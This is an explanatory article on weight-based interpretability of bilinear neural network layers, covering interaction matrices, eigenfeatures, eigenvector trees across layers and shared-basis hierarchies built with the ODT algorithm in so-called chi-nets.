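# Building later-layer features from earlier-layer eigenfeatures in bilinear networks

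## What is a bilinear layer, and what are its eigenfeatures?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier starts from pixel brightnesses and ends with one score per class, and training sets the weights in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which patterns in the input matter to the network's scores (its features) and how later features arise from earlier ones. They usually find features by running data through a network and recording the numbers inside. This method can show which features are present, but not how the weights build them.

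A bilinear layer is a kind of layer whose weights are much easier to analyse directly. It applies two matrices, W and V, to the same input x, multiplies the two results entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙), and sends the products through a third matrix P:

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a finite list of these products and their weights describes the output exactly. A standard ReLU layer applies one matrix and sets every negative result to zero. Which results are negative depends on all the inputs together, so no fixed list of pairwise terms reproduces the layer's output.

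A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without its nonlinear function. Gated linear units, which many current language models use, multiply two factors, one of which first passes through that function. Removing it seems to hurt performance only a little. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models of 500 million parameters with bilinear layers and a similarly altered attention mechanism. These models needed about 4% more batches of data to match the loss of the ordinary design. Allowing for caveats, Riggs personally estimates that they are between 15% worse and 10% better.

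### The interaction matrix

Suppose a researcher cares about one particular output of the layer, or one weighted combination of outputs. Call that combination the output direction u. In a digit classifier, u might be the combination that gives the score for "3". Write Wₐ and Vₐ for the a-th rows of W and V, and cₐ for the weight with which the a-th product enters u (the a-th entry of Pᵀu). The output along u is

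Σₐ cₐ (Wₐ·x)(Vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ cₐ WₐVₐᵀ

Q is the interaction matrix for u. Its entry in row j and column k is the weight on the product of input j and input k.

Different matrices Q can give the same output. The product of inputs 1 and 2 is the same as the product of inputs 2 and 1, so only the sum of the two matching entries of Q affects the output. More generally, any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. The antisymmetric part therefore never affects the output, and from here on Q means the symmetric part alone.

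Two layers with different W and V can compute the same function, and symmetrising also removes this ambiguity. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that symmetric matrices correspond one to one with quadratic functions (and likewise for higher degrees), so two layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised weights Q agree.

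Symmetric matrices have another convenient property. By the spectral theorem, a real symmetric matrix of size d has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the stretching factors λ₁, …, λ_d (the eigenvalues) are real numbers. Written in those directions, the output is

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each vᵢ is an eigenfeature, an input direction that contributes its eigenvalue times its squared overlap with the input. With 300 inputs, Q holds 45,150 separate pairwise weights, and the eigenfeatures replace them with 300 squares that do not interact. The formula is exact and needs no data. Keeping only the k terms with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign) gives a shorter description, and the result is the rank-k matrix closest to Q.

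For example, a layer with two inputs might compute a single product, (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), which u picks out. The outer product of W's row (2, 1) and V's row (1, 2) is the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). Averaging it with its transpose gives rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). The eigenvectors of this averaged matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. Neither eigenvector is a row of W or V. The table compares the product with the two eigenfeature terms on a few inputs.

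| Input (x₁, x₂) | Product computed directly | Term from (1, 1)/√2 | Term from (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

### How to read an eigenfeature

The overall sign of an eigenfeature is arbitrary. Replacing (1, −1) with (−1, 1) doesn't change the output, because the overlap with the input is squared. The sign of the eigenvalue does matter, because an eigenfeature with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

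The last column of the table shows a less obvious consequence of the square. For the direction (1, −1), an input on either entry alone gives −0.25, and equal inputs on both cancel to zero. This is the pattern of the logical "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both). When an eigenfeature is an image with positive and negative regions, a picture that lights up only one set of regions produces a large term, and a picture that lights up both sets equally produces almost none, so the negative regions do not mark pixels that should be dark.

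How much an eigenfeature matters in practice depends on both its eigenvalue and how much real inputs overlap with its direction. Even an eigenfeature with a large eigenvalue has very little effect if real inputs barely overlap with it.

### Where the idea came from, and the digit eigenfeatures

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) made the original case for studying these layers. A network may represent far more features than it has neurons, possibly exponentially more, which would be too many for anyone to list. Sharkey hoped instead to understand a smaller set of primitive features and the rule that combines them, much as a programmer can understand a program without going through every possible run. Bilinear layers suit this plan because, when the input is a sum of features, the output splits into one term for each pair of features (including each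 feature paired with itself), and each pair can be studied separately. The note contains no experiments and leaves open which decomposition of the weights would be useful.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced the eigenvector method and tried it on small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. A longer follow-up paper, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms, Sharkey and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), extended the analysis to language models of 6, 12 and 16 layers.

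The clearest results in both papers come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the basic network, an embedding matrix turns the image into a few hundred numbers, one bilinear layer transforms them, and an unembedding matrix turns the result into ten scores, one per digit. The unembedding row for a digit is the output direction u. The eigenvectors of u's interaction matrix are in the embedded space, but because the embedding is linear, multiplying each one by the transpose of the embedding matrix turns it back into an image.

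Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero, and a handful of eigenfeatures account for nearly all of the accuracy. Many of the leading eigenfeatures look like a digit or a piece of one. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues found that the two strongest positive eigenfeatures detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenfeatures are harder to describe, but they mostly match evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. On a companion set of clothing images, the eigenfeatures look more like edge detectors, and one for trousers is centred on the gap between the legs.

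Some of these pictures are misleading on their own. In the digit 1 spectrum of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the three images that most strongly activate the first positive eigenfeature are all 4s. The first negative eigenfeature responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which appear in a 4 but not in a 1, so they expect the two terms to cancel on a 4. The second positive eigenfeature contains 1s of one slant in its positive regions and of another slant in its negative regions, which is possible because squaring removes the sign. Because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other, the decomposition may also split what a person would call one feature across several eigenvectors.

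A bilinear layer does not guarantee digit-like eigenfeatures, which also depend on training. Without noise added to the training images, the leading eigenfeatures put heavy weight on stray pixels, many of them near the border, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues treat this as a benefit because it lets them spot overfitting from the weights alone.

### The constant input

A layer that only multiplies pairs of inputs gives the same output for x and −x, because flipping the sign of every input leaves every product unchanged. It also cannot express a linear term such as 3x₁.

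The remedy is to append an extra input fixed at 1. A product of x₁ with this constant input is just x₁, and the product of the constant with itself is a constant. This is equivalent to adding biases b and c inside the two factors, as the expansion shows:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx ⊙ Vx) + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + (b ⊙ c)

The first bracket contains the pairwise interactions, the second is linear in x, and the third does not depend on x. The linear weights are in the enlarged interaction matrix, in the row and column for the constant input. An eigenvector of that matrix generally has a component β along the constant input, so its term becomes λ(v·x + β)², and a pattern and its negative no longer contribute equally to the output.

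Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because accuracy did not suffer. One task, from a public interpretability challenge, did need them. In it, a network labels an MNIST image "true" if the image closely resembles a particular handwritten 1 or that image's complement (every brightness subtracted from one), and "false" otherwise. The decomposition, applied to the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs, gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenfeature was the target image itself. Because the overlap with the input is squared, this one direction covers both the match to the target and the match to its complement. But the network also needs a constant threshold for how much similarity is enough, which a bias provides. Models trained without a bias learned quadratic patterns in the training data that did not generalise well.

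The constant is also useful when layers are stacked. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the network's polynomial, so three layers without a constant input can produce only products of exactly eight inputs. Adding the constant allows terms of any lower degree as well. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) add it to every layer in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, arguing that real problems often depend on low-degree terms.

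### Cores, bonds and the trouble with depth

Discussing several layers at once requires two more terms from the mathematics of tensor networks. The first is a core, which is the full set of a layer's interaction matrices stacked into a three-dimensional block: one axis for the output and two for the pair of inputs. The interaction matrix for any direction u is a weighted sum of the block's slices. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has a core of almost 17 million entries, although W, V and P specify all of them with far fewer weights. In each slice, as Dooms and colleagues describe, a diagonal entry multiplies an input by itself, an off-diagonal entry lets one input gate another, and an entry in the constant's row or column acts as a linear weight.

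A bond is the vector space between two cores. The list of numbers that one layer outputs and the next takes as input is a point in that space, so a direction in the bond is both an output direction for the layer below and an input direction for the layer above.

With a single bilinear layer, we can interpret both the output directions, which are the scores for the ten digits, and the input directions, which are images. With two layers, we can directly interpret only one side of each core. The last core's output directions are still the digit scores, and its interaction matrices still have eigenvectors. But those eigenvectors are directions in the bond, and no matrix turns them back into images, since every coordinate of the bond is itself a quadratic function of the pixels. The first core's eigenfeatures could be shown as images, but computing them requires an output direction, and the directions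 of the bond have no labels.

Multiplying the layers out into a single polynomial is impractical. Two layers without a constant input, applied to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, give a fourth-degree polynomial with about 16 billion coefficients for each digit. For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. This works, but the directions then depend on the autoencoder's training data, and reading the weights was supposed to avoid that dependence. In a three-layer network, the middle core takes its inputs from the first layer and passes its outputs to the third, so it can't be interpreted directly in terms of pixels or scores.

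## How is a later feature written as products of earlier features?

Directions in a bond have no labels, but each eigenvector of the last core can serve as an output direction for the layer below. A researcher can therefore decompose the last layer first, then decompose the layer below once for each of those eigenvectors. This links a digit's score to a set of images using only the weights.

### Composing two layers

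Take a network with two bilinear layers. Call its input x, the first layer's output h, and the score of interest y. The second layer's interaction matrix for y has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, so

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)²

Each overlap vᵢ·h is a weighted combination of the first layer's outputs. The first layer therefore has an interaction matrix for it, with eigenvectors wᵢⱼ and eigenvalues μᵢⱼ:

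vᵢ·h = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)²

The index i is a reminder that every vᵢ has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors, which we can call its children. Putting the second formula into the first and multiplying out the outer square gives

y = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ λᵢ μᵢⱼ μᵢₖ (wᵢⱼ·x)² (wᵢₖ·x)²

The score is now a weighted sum of products of two squared first-layer overlaps. The formula is exact if it includes every term.

Eigenvectors within a single decomposition do not interact, so the contributions of vᵢ's children to vᵢ·h add up. The second layer then squares this sum, which multiplies each child's contribution by every other child's. Suppose λᵢ is 1 and two children each contribute 1 to vᵢ·h for some image. Either child alone would give 1² = 1, but both together give 2² = 4, so the pair works somewhat like a logical "and". If one child contributes 1 and the other −1, either alone still gives 1, but both together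 give 0. Children of different second-layer eigenvectors never multiply each other.

The signs of the children's eigenvalues μᵢⱼ only have meaning relative to each other, because replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ flips them all and leaves the score unchanged. Siblings reinforce each other if their signs match and cancel if they don't. Whether the whole branch raises or lowers the score depends on λᵢ alone.

A single bilinear layer combines its inputs only in pairs, which Sharkey calls "additively pairwise". Two stacked layers lose this form when described in terms of pixels, because their terms multiply four pixels. The composition formula recovers it by describing one layer at a time, with first-layer features written in terms of pairs of inputs and the score in terms of pairs of first-layer features.

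The same scheme applies if the second layer receives a constant 1 alongside h. The layer then squares vᵢ·h + βᵢ, where βᵢ is the eigenvector's component along the constant. Expanding the square adds terms of the form 2λᵢβᵢμᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)², in which a first-layer feature contributes to the score without being multiplied by another feature.

### A worked example

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², and the second layer multiplies them, so that y = h₁h₂. The second layer's interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Written out, the score is

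y = ½((h₁ + h₂)/√2)² − ½((h₁ − h₂)/√2)² = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)²

Next, each of the two eigenvectors becomes an output direction for the first layer. For (1, 1)/√2, the first layer's interaction matrix has rows (1, ½)/√2 and (½, −1)/√2, and its eigenvalues are ±√(5/8), or about ±0.79. For (1, −1)/√2, the diagonal entries change sign and the eigenvalues stay the same. The table shows the calculation for all four children with the input x = (2, 1), which gives h = (2, 3).

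| Second-layer eigenvector | Child | Child's eigenvalue | Squared overlap with x | Contribution to the parent's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0.973, 0.230) | 0.79 | 4.74 | 3.74 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (−0.230, 0.973) | −0.79 | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0.230, 0.973) | 0.79 | 2.05 | 1.62 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0.973, −0.230) | −0.79 | 2.95 | −2.33 |

The first two contributions add up to about 3.54. Squaring that and multiplying by ½ gives 6.25. The last two add up to about −0.71, and squaring that and multiplying by −½ gives −0.25. The score is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, which matches 2 × 3.

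The decomposition is correct, but it is not the simplest description of this network. The score is a single product, and since h₂ factors into (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), we can write it as

y = x₁ · x₂ · (x₁ − x₂) · (x₁ + x₂)

The eigenvectors spread this computation over two branches and four first-layer directions. Multiplying out the squares gives two fourth powers and one cross term per branch, for six different products in total. None of the four directions matches any of the factors above, so someone who saw only the eigenvectors would struggle to notice that the network multiplies two simple quantities together.

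### Why one product becomes two squares

The example is an instance of the identity ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². An eigendecomposition has only squared terms, so a product appears in it as a difference between two squares.

Let a = p·x and b = q·x be two linear functions of the input. The interaction matrix for their product ab has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(p·q + |p||q|) and ½(p·q − |p||q|). Unless p and q are parallel, one of these is positive and the other is negative. For the earlier example (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), p·q is 4 and |p||q| is 5, so the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5. When p and q are perpendicular, as they are in the second layer of the worked example, the two eigenvalues are equal and opposite.

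In their follow-up paper, Pearce and colleagues found a similar pair in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. They examined one output feature of a bilinear layer, taken from a sparse autoencoder. It is active on words such as "not" and "never", and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. The input features that matter most to it are those that promote negative words, such as "bad", and those that mark a negation. These two kinds interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with themselves, so the output feature needs both, like an "and" gate.

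The interaction matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector becomes much more active. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that the pattern can occur in a real network but not how often it does.

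The circuit could be described by a table of interactions between known features, which reads as "negation times negative sentiment", or by the pair of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors give a shorter list of terms, but each eigenvector may mix things that a person would prefer to keep separate. The table avoids this mixing but requires the researcher to have the features already. Sharkey also keeps the product form, treating one of the layer's two factors as a "modifier" that scales the other.

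*Bilinear*, a documentation page for a code library that analyses these networks, uses the difference of squares to rewrite a layer so that W and V become the same matrix. A layer with two different input matrices has two paths through each unit, and the number of paths can grow exponentially over several layers. With a single matrix, each unit squares its input. This doubles the number of units, because every product needs one square for the sum and another for the difference.

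### The eigenvector tree

The workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues extends the two-layer calculation to any depth under the name "full model eigendecomposition". It works from the output back to the input:

1. Choose a class, and take its row of the unembedding matrix as the output direction u.
2. Compute the last layer's symmetric interaction matrix for u, and find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
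3. Use each of these eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer below, and decompose that layer's interaction matrix in the same way.
4. Repeat the previous step for every new eigenvector until the first layer is done.
5. Use the embedding matrix to turn each first-layer eigenvector into an image, as in a one-layer network.

The result is one eigenvector tree per class. The root is the unembedding vector, and every other node is an eigenvector. An edge connects an eigenvector to the output direction that produced it, and the size of the eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how important the edge is. The leaves are the first-layer eigenvectors, which are the only ones applied directly to the image.

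To compute a score from the tree, we start at the leaves. Each leaf's overlap with the input is squared and multiplied by the leaf's eigenvalue, and the results for all the children of a node add up to that node's overlap. The same calculation then repeats one level up, until the contributions reach the root. For three layers, with νᵢⱼₖ for the eigenvalues of the first layer, this amounts to

y = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (Σₖ νᵢⱼₖ (wᵢⱼₖ·x)²)²)²

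The shape of the tree shows where any two input features interact. Two leaves with the same parent multiply each other in the second layer, which squares the parent's overlap. Two leaves that share only a grandparent don't multiply until the third layer. If their branches meet only at the root, their effects add. Pearce and colleagues call such a network "decompiled" because the tree makes explicit all the interactions that are implicit in the weight matrices.

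Sibling eigenvectors in the tree are always perpendicular, but eigenvectors from different decompositions can overlap, as Pearce and colleagues note in the follow-up. In the worked example, (0.973, 0.230) and (0.973, −0.230) belong to different branches and are only about 27 degrees apart. A large tree can therefore contain many near-copies of the same image under different parents without marking them as related.

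### How large the tree gets

Most of the MNIST networks in the workshop paper have 300 dimensions in each bond, so each node has 300 children and the number of leaves is 300 raised to the number of layers.

| For one class | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, keeping everything | 90,000 | 27 million |
| Leaves, keeping ten children per node | 100 | 1,000 |
| Degree of the polynomial | 4 | 8 |
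| Monomials of that degree in 784 pixels | about 16 billion | about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The comparison with the polynomial slightly overstates how compact the tree is. Each leaf is a direction made up of 300 numbers, whereas a monomial has a single coefficient, so the 90,000 leaves for one class contain 27 million numbers. Some of the reduction also comes from the embedding, which maps 784 pixels to 300 numbers before the first bilinear layer. Even in those 300 numbers, there are about 344 million monomials of degree four, roughly 25 times as many as the 13.5 million distinct products in the two-layer composition formula.

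The full tree is far larger than the network, however, which has only 360,000 weights in the W and V matrices of both layers combined. This is because the tree repeats its description of the first layer for every second-layer eigenvector, 300 times per class. All 90,000 leaves are directions in the same 300-dimensional space, so at most 300 of them can be linearly independent.

A person could read the tree only after pruning. With ten children per node, two layers leave 100 images and 550 distinct products per class. Results from one-layer networks give some support for keeping ten. Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy, and the loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. Ten per node may not be enough in a deeper network, because any error in a lower layer passes through another squaring before it reaches the score.

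### Why the eigenvalue is a poor guide for pruning

Pruning a tree by dropping the children with the smallest eigenvalues at each node, as one would in a single layer, can remove the most important branch. This is because an eigenvalue in one layer does not indicate how large the activations from the layer below will be.

For example, suppose the first layer computes h₁ = 0.5x₁² and h₂ = 5x₂², and the second layer computes y = h₁² + 0.1h₂². For the input (1, 1), the h₂ branch contributes 2.5 to y and the h₁ branch contributes 0.25, even though the second layer's eigenvalue for h₂ is ten times smaller (0.1 versus 1). Pruning the smaller eigenvalue would remove 2.5 of the total 2.75.

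The eigenvalues also depend on the arbitrary scale of the first layer's outputs. We could make the first layer's second output ten times larger and shrink the second layer's weights to compensate. The network would compute the same scores, but the eigenvalue of the h₂ branch would fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

Multiplying the eigenvalues along each path, as in the weights λᵢμᵢⱼμᵢₖ, would give the right ranking in this example but would miss the interactions between siblings. If pruning a child changes its parent's overlap by δ, the score changes by λᵢ(2(vᵢ·h)δ + δ²), so the effect depends on the parent's overlap before pruning.

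In the worked example with x = (2, 1), removing the second child raises the score from 6 to 6.76. Nearly all of the child's effect comes from its product with its sibling. The term that involves only this child, its fourth power, adds about 0.02 to the score.

An alternative is to rank eigenvectors by their average activation on real images, as Pearce and colleagues did for some of their one-layer results. The most active eigenvector for a class often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so in one layer the rankings by activation and by eigenvalue tend to agree at the top. Ranking by activation also favoured eigenvectors that looked like more complete digits, since these overlap more with the inputs. Unlike the decomposition itself, this ranking requires data.

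Another option is to use the weights to rank directions by their importance as measured from another point in the network, usually the output. This ranking takes into account everything that later layers do with a direction. *Diagonalisation*, a companion page to *Bilinear*, contrasts it with a direction's local importance within its own layer.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues use the tree to decompose a two-layer MNIST network, and find that each digit typically has one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. They consider the method unlikely to be useful for very large models or for realistic ones with attention, because the number of leaves grows exponentially with depth. But they suggest that it may still help as a theoretical tool for studying how networks without attention build complex features and for finding submodules in them.

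Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) summarize the work briefly online in *Bilinear Decomposition*. They too describe the approach as feasible only for shallow models, and add that they were looking for ways to reduce the number of eigenvectors. The follow-up paper mentions decompiling later layers as one possible source of output directions, but its experiments do not use this method. Dooms and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by giving each layer a single set of features that all features in the next layer share.

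## How can all features of a layer share one basis?

All features of a layer can share one basis because the leaves of an eigenvector tree are highly redundant. In the two-layer MNIST network, 300 shared directions can express all 90,000 leaves.

In a shared-basis hierarchy, each bond has one set of features, and every feature in the next bond combines products from that set. If a₁, …, a_h are the activations of the features in one bond, then feature l in the next bond has the activation

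bₗ = Σⱼ Σₖ (Fₗ)ⱼₖ aⱼaₖ

Here Fₗ is the interaction matrix of feature l, and the core holds these matrices for all the features. Each additional layer adds a core and a set of features, so the size of the description is proportional to the depth. The table compares this description, keeping ten features per bond, with a pruned tree that keeps ten children per node.

| | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
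|---|---|---|---|
| Input images in the tree, for one class | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Input images in the shared-basis hierarchy, for all classes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Distinct core weights in the shared-basis hierarchy | 1,100 | 1,650 | 3,300 |

The disadvantage is that features in the same bond now interact. In the tree, each interaction matrix is described by its own eigenvectors, so it has no cross terms. A single basis can remove the cross terms from several symmetric matrices only if the matrices commute, meaning that any two of them give the same product in either order. Nothing requires the matrices in a trained layer to commute. The two in the earlier worked example don't, because x₁x₂ has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, while x₁² − x₂² has (1, 0) and (0, 1).

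Cross terms can also make a description simpler. The output in that example is the product h₁h₂, which the tree could only represent as a difference of two squares. With h₁ and h₂ as shared features, a single off-diagonal weight represents the product.

### The χ-net and its unfolded tree

Dooms and colleagues build their shared-basis hierarchies in an architecture they call a χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It consists of an embedding matrix, L bilinear layers with constant inputs, and an unembedding matrix. In a three-layer network, we can call the embedding f₀, the cores f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the unembedding f₄. Bond 1 joins the embedding to the first core, and bond 4 joins the last core to the unembedding.

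Each bilinear layer makes two copies of its input and feeds them to the core. The core is linear in each copy separately, so the copying is the only nonlinear step in the network.

Drawing every copy separately unfolds the network into a tree. The last core needs two copies of the second layer's output, so the tree contains two copies of the second core. These need four copies of the first core, which need eight copies of the embedding. The same image enters at all eight leaves, and the class scores come out at the root. All copies of a core have the same weights.

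The unfolded tree splits into two identical branches at each layer, unlike the eigenvector tree, in which each node branches into hundreds of different directions. The unfolded tree is linear in each of its eight inputs, so we can apply methods designed for linear maps. We don't have to build the full tree, because calculations on it need only one copy of each core.

The architecture also needs normalisation during training. Without constant inputs, doubling the input to three bilinear layers multiplies the output by 2⁸, or 256, so activations can easily explode or vanish. A common remedy is to divide each activation vector by its length, but then the network is no longer a polynomial. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average over the batch. After training, this average is fixed, and they absorb it into a neighbouring weight matrix.

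### Which basis to choose

We can choose the shared features in infinitely many ways. If we multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and multiply both inputs of the next core by its inverse, the network computes the same scores, but the features in the bond are different.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose "compressive refinement" as a general principle for using such freedom. It means restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function. They also caution that a network's layers need not match intelligible units of computation. A shared-basis hierarchy assumes they do, since it looks for features only in the bonds between layers.

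The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. Applying it to each core separately is one way to choose a basis, but a ranking within one layer can be misleading, as it was for pruning the tree.

Suppose a first layer has two features, h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and the output is y = 0.01h₁ + 5h₂.

| Feature | Size within the layer | Weight in the output | Effect on the output |
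|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = 10x₁² | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| h₂ = x₂² | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who ranks features by size within the layer and keeps only the top one would keep h₁. For the input (1, 1), this preserves 0.1 of the output of 5.1. Ranking by effect on the output would keep h₂, which preserves 5.

Dooms and colleagues propose ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), an algorithm that ranks directions by their effect on the whole network. ODT adapts a method for compressing large tensors that Grasedyck developed in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2009). Grasedyck's method generalises the SVD from matrices to tensors with any number of axes.

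Sharing one basis relies on a format called hierarchical Tucker, which represents a large tensor as a tree of small ones. Leys, Meerbergen and colleagues explain in *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026) that the tree describes nested subspaces, each inside the space of products of the subspaces below it. In an unfolded χ-net, these subspaces correspond to the features of each bond. A general tensor with eight axes needs seven cores and eight matrices at the leaves. A three-layer χ-net has the same tree but only three distinct cores and one distinct leaf matrix, because its weights repeat.

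### Orthogonalisation

ODT first removes arbitrary differences in scale, and overlaps between the features of a layer. It works from the input to the output.

Flattening each interaction matrix into one long row and stacking the rows turns a core into a matrix. With h features in each bond, the matrix has h rows and h² columns. An RQ decomposition factors it into R times Q. The rows of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The square matrix R contains everything else, including the original sizes of the features.

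Q becomes the new core. R can't simply be dropped, so the algorithm multiplies it into the next core. That core receives two copies of the layer's output, so R has to go into both of its inputs. In symbols,

f₀ = R₀Q₀

fᵢ(Rᵢ₋₁ ⊗ Rᵢ₋₁) = RᵢQᵢ for i = 1, …, L

where the symbol ⊗ means that one copy of R acts on each input. For the interaction matrices of the next core, this step replaces every F with RᵀFR. The last remainder has no further core to enter, so it goes into the unembedding. The result is a new unembedding matrix, U.

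None of this changes the network's scores. Every core is now "isometric", meaning that QQᵀ is the identity. So the squared entries of each interaction matrix sum to one, and any two interaction matrices in the same core are orthogonal.

This property also holds for whole branches of the tree. Suppose S is the matrix for everything below one input of a core, and SSᵀ is the identity. The matrix for the branch that includes the core is then Q(S ⊗ S). Multiplying it by its transpose gives Q(SSᵀ ⊗ SSᵀ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ, which is the identity. Since the embedding is also isometric, the property holds for every branch by induction. As a result, the sum of the squared entries of U equals that of the entire unfolded tensor, which would be far too large to write down.

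In the toy network, the features have sizes 10 and 1 and don't overlap, so R is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Multiplying the output weights 0.01 and 5 by R gives U = (0.1, 5), the effects in the last column of the table.

### Diagonalisation

The next step ranks the directions in every bond. It goes in the opposite direction, from the output back to the input.

Cutting one bond in the unfolded tree separates the branch below the cut from the rest of the tree. The rest is a linear map from the bond to the outputs and all the other leaves, so we can write it as a matrix C with one column per feature of the bond. A feature with a long column has a large effect on the network, and two features whose columns overlap have partly the same effect.

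The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix G = CᵀC are the squared lengths of the columns of C, and its other entries are the overlaps between them. The eigenvectors of G are directions whose effects do not overlap, and its eigenvalues are the squared sizes of those effects. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the singular values of the network at that bond.

C is too large to compute. In a three-layer network for ten digits and 784 pixels, seven other leaves remain after cutting bond 1, so C has 10 × 784⁷ rows, or about 1.8 × 10²¹. The Gram matrix is only h × h.

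The isometric cores allow us to compute G without C. Every branch that hangs off the path between the cut and the root appears in CᵀC together with its own transpose. Since each branch is isometric, the two cancel to the identity. Only the cores on the path remain, and we can process them one at a time:

G = UᵀU at the last bond

Gᵢ = Σₗ Σₘ (Gᵢ₊₁)ₗₘ FₗFₘ at every bond below it

where Fₗ and Fₘ are interaction matrices in the core between bonds i and i + 1. The formula becomes easier to read if we use the eigenvectors of Gᵢ₊₁ as the features of the upper bond. Writing sₗ for their singular values, we get

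Gᵢ = Σₗ sₗ² Fₗ²

A direction in the lower bond ranks highly if it has large weights in the interaction matrices of high-ranking features. Positive and negative weights count equally because each Fₗ is squared.

All copies of a bond at the same depth have the same Gram matrix, so one calculation per layer covers the whole tree. At every bond, the eigenvalues add up to the squared norm of the network. Since G at the last bond is UᵀU, a network with ten outputs can have at most ten nonzero eigenvalues there, so we can always reduce that bond to ten directions without changing any score.

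The toy network illustrates this last property. Its U is (0.1, 5), so the Gram matrix at the upper bond has rows (0.01, 0.5) and (0.5, 25), with eigenvalues 25.01 and 0. Since there is only one output, the algorithm merges h₁ and h₂ into one direction that reproduces y exactly. One bond lower, the recursion gives a diagonal Gram matrix with entries 0.01 and 25. The singular values are 0.1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so ODT would keep x₂.

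However, the ranking does not always determine a unique basis. In the earlier example y = h₁h₂, orthogonalisation rescales the features to g₁ = √2x₁x₂ and g₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)/√2, and the output is y = g₁g₂. The Gram matrix of their bond is ¼ times the identity, so both features have the same eigenvalue and every rotation of them is equally valid. One rotation gives (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and (g₁ − g₂)/√2, which turn the product back into a difference of squares, and ODT has no rule for preferring the product, even though it is easier to read.

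### Truncation

The presentation *Introducing χ-nets* by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues summarises the rest of the procedure as folding the eigenvectors into the network. For each bond, let Vᵢ be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of Gᵢ, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Multiplying the core below the bond by Vᵢᵀ and both inputs of the core above by Vᵢ makes the eigenvectors the new features. If Vᵢ keeps all its columns, VᵢVᵢᵀ is the identity, so the network's output is unchanged.

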